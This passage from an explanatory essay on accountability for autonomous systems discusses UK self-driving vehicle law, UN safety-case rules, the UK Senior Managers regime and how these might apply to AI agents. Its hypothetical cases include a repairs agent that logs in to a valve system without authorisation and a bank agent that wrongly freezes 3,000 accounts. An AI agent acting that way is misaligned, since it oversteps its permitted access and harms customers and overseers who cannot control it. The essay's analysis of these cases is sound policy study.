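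The result would change if the company's cars had already braked late at three painted crossings in Bristol and the company had left this out of a required report. It would then have withheld information about a heightened risk of this kind of incident, and could be prosecuted for the aggravated offence. The scheme uses insurance and civil sanctions for incidents the company honestly did not foresee, and reserves its heaviest penalties for companies that had warning of a risk and did not disclose it.

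### Safety cases and the UN rules

The British Act leaves open exactly how a company should show that its vehicle is safe enough. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted two regulations on how to do this. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, including Britain and EU members. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate agreement that also includes countries outside that system, such as the United States and China.

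Under these rules, the manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. Feng and colleagues' "autonomy case" for AI agents is a similar document. One small part of an invented safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car gives way to pedestrians at crossings at least as reliably as a competent human driver.
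- **Evidence:** results from test tracks, simulations and 200,000 recorded crossings on public roads.
- **Assumption:** crossings follow the national rules on road markings.

Writing down the assumption lets someone outside the company challenge it. A reviewer who has seen a crossing painted for a festival could object before anyone is hurt. A safety case can also explain what the car does when it fails to recognise what it sees, even though it cannot list situations nobody has thought of, and a reviewer can ask for a test of that response. The weakness is that Priya's car was confident, so it would not have used its procedure for unfamiliar markings.

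The manufacturer also needs a safety management system for finding and handling risks throughout a vehicle's life. It should specify who can stop a release, who is told about near misses, and who checks that a software update has not made something worse. These jobs are often left unassigned when a product changes gradually, as the repairs agent did.

The standard is a competent and careful human driver. This works well at the painted crossing, because a person would probably see pedestrians waiting at the kerb and guess what the waves were for. The standard is harder to apply to vehicles that make fewer mistakes than people but different ones. A car might have half as many accidents as human drivers and still hit someone at a crossing that any learner would have recognised. Whether it meets the standard depends on whether the assessor judges its average record or each situation separately.

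Finally, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems, which can supply evidence that testing cannot. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would take less than three years to cover the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's comparison with human drivers requires. The public bears the risk while this evidence is being gathered, which is one reason to have an insurer committed to paying from the first day.

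The UN rules are technical and do not determine who pays or who faces punishment. In Britain, a vehicle with technical approval still needs separate authorisation before legal responsibility moves away from the driver. China has its own national standard from 2026, so a manufacturer that wants to sell the same car in London and Shanghai will probably have to satisfy two sets of assessors.

### Naming managers in financial firms

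The vehicle scheme mostly assigns responsibility to companies. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covers financial firms, also assigns it to individuals. A firm divides the key areas of its business among senior managers, applies to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for their approval, and records what each one is accountable for in a Statement of Responsibilities. Each manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in their area. Firms must also certify that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

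Suppose a bank uses an AI agent that can freeze accounts when it suspects fraud. One Friday evening it freezes 3,000 accounts because their owners' wages have arrived from an unfamiliar payroll company. Nobody foresaw this, but one manager's statement of responsibilities has included fraud controls for two years. The FCA can question her without first searching the bank for someone who chose to freeze the accounts. It can ask whether she knew what the agent could do on its own, whether a sudden rise in frozen accounts set off an alarm, and whether anyone on duty that evening could stop the agent. She could have arranged all of this without foreseeing the problem with the payroll company.

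Mills suggests a reason to name people as well as firms. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat penalties as a cost of growth, but a manager who is personally accountable has more reason to object. Her duty is only to take reasonable steps. If she took them, she should face no personal penalty, though the bank would still have to put things right for its customers.

According to Mills, the regime works well when people use AI as a tool, work alongside it, or decide whether to follow its recommendations. It becomes harder to apply when a person only approves what the AI has prepared, and harder still when a person only observes. In that last case, he expects firms to struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. He concludes that accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise", though he also warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible in practice.

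These two statements are compatible if a person can be named without being given power. The manager's name stays in the document however much the agent does. If the agent makes 50,000 decisions a day and a supplier changes the underlying model without telling her, she may have little influence over the result, which would put her in much the same position as Danks's radiologist.

Reed and colleagues are more pessimistic. They point out that British financial regulation explicitly relies on people to foresee risks and devise controls, and argue that this basis for responsibility "may become increasingly unworkable" with autonomous AI. Their argument is convincing if "reasonable steps" means predicting what the agent will do, but less so if it means restricting the agent's permissions, watching the results and keeping the ability to stop it, because a manager can do those things without being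 able to predict the agent's behavior.

The rules do not yet make clear which of these the FCA will expect. No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change, but firms wanted guidance on how to apply it. He recommends that the FCA clarify how managers can show they took reasonable steps, and hopes that more transparent models and better testing tools will make it easier for them to do so. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expects the regime to stay the same, with clarification for autonomous AI and a publication on good and poor practice later in the year.

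Mills is more cautious about the FCA's own AI. He recommends that the AI prepare actions for human supervisors to approve, but not act while they only observe. A bank manager whose name is on the statement might reasonably want the same rule for the AI agents she is responsible for.

### What carries over to AI agents

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes adapting the vehicle Acts to AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest two levels, the user supervises narrow tasks and remains largely liable. At the next two, responsibility begins to shift towards developers and integrators. At the highest level, developers and providers bear more of the liability because the user has little control. Courts would use the levels to judge how much care each party could reasonably have taken.

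The principle that liability should follow control is sound, and it would protect the property manager in the valve case. But the British scheme is less gradual than Interface suggests. A vehicle either passes or fails the self-driving test in given conditions, and responsibility moves when someone switches on an authorised feature. The scheme is valuable largely because everyone knows this beforehand. Under Interface's proposal, a judge might have to decide after the accident whether the repairs agent was at level three or level four, and its level could differ between spending money and using passwords. The brief also groups the parties into "developer" and "user", which leaves the model's developer and the software firm to argue over who pays.

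Reed and colleagues doubt that vehicle regulation offers general lessons, because it is specific to one activity. The differences are large:

| What the vehicle scheme relies on | The repairs agent |
|---|---|
| One task, driving, in stated conditions | Any task that a mailbox and browser allow |
| An authority that can refuse or withdraw permission | A firm that launches the product when it chooses |
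| Compulsory insurance | Insurance only if the firm or its customer buys it |
| Detailed traffic law and a familiar human standard | No agreed standard for how a careful repairs assistant behaves |
| A number plate and a public register | Possibly no sign of whose agent it was |

Even parts of the Act that look easy to copy can fail in a new setting. A legislature might penalise a company whenever its agent does something that would be an offence if a person did it. If it also copied the Act's assumption that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind, the rule would not cover hacking. In English law, hacking is an offence only if the person knows their access is unauthorised, so the agent that logged in to the valve would have committed no infraction. The legislature could instead assume that the imaginary person knew everything the agent had read.

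The Act also authorises particular features, an approach that transfers better to AI agents. A car can have permission to drive itself on motorways and nowhere else. The software firm could likewise accept responsibility for its agent's bookings with 40 named plumbing companies and keep everything else switched off.

The takeover rules may be the most useful part, and companies could write them into a contract without waiting for legislation. A supplier could then move responsibility to its customer only if it had first built a handover that worked. If the repairs agent needed a decision on Saturday night, its request would have to reach someone and give them enough time to answer. The agent would have to keep things safe while it waited and do something safe if nobody replied. The property manager would become responsible only after the time had run out, and even then not for the agent's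 failure to handle the lack of a reply.

Insurance is harder to copy without a law. Interface proposes that insurers compensate victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, as they do with vehicles. The scheme needs the agent logs and identifiers that Interface suggests, because victims may not know whose agent harmed them, as in the Hugging Face breach. Insurers would also need a simple test of whether the agent was acting alone, like the test of whether a car was driving itself. A record of the last action a person approved might be enough.

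Finance already has a regulator, so it could get closer to the vehicle scheme. Mills recommends minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including a link to an identity and a verifiable mandate that states what the agent may do, its limits and how to revoke it. He would develop these standards through the FCA's work on sharing financial data, though he admits that this work may move more slowly than AI adoption.

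However, the FCA's authority covers only regulated activity. About 26% of people in Mills's research trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realise that the formal routes to redress will not apply. Someone who loses savings because of a bank's agent can complain to a firm with a named manager, but there may have been no requirement to name one for a general-purpose assistant.
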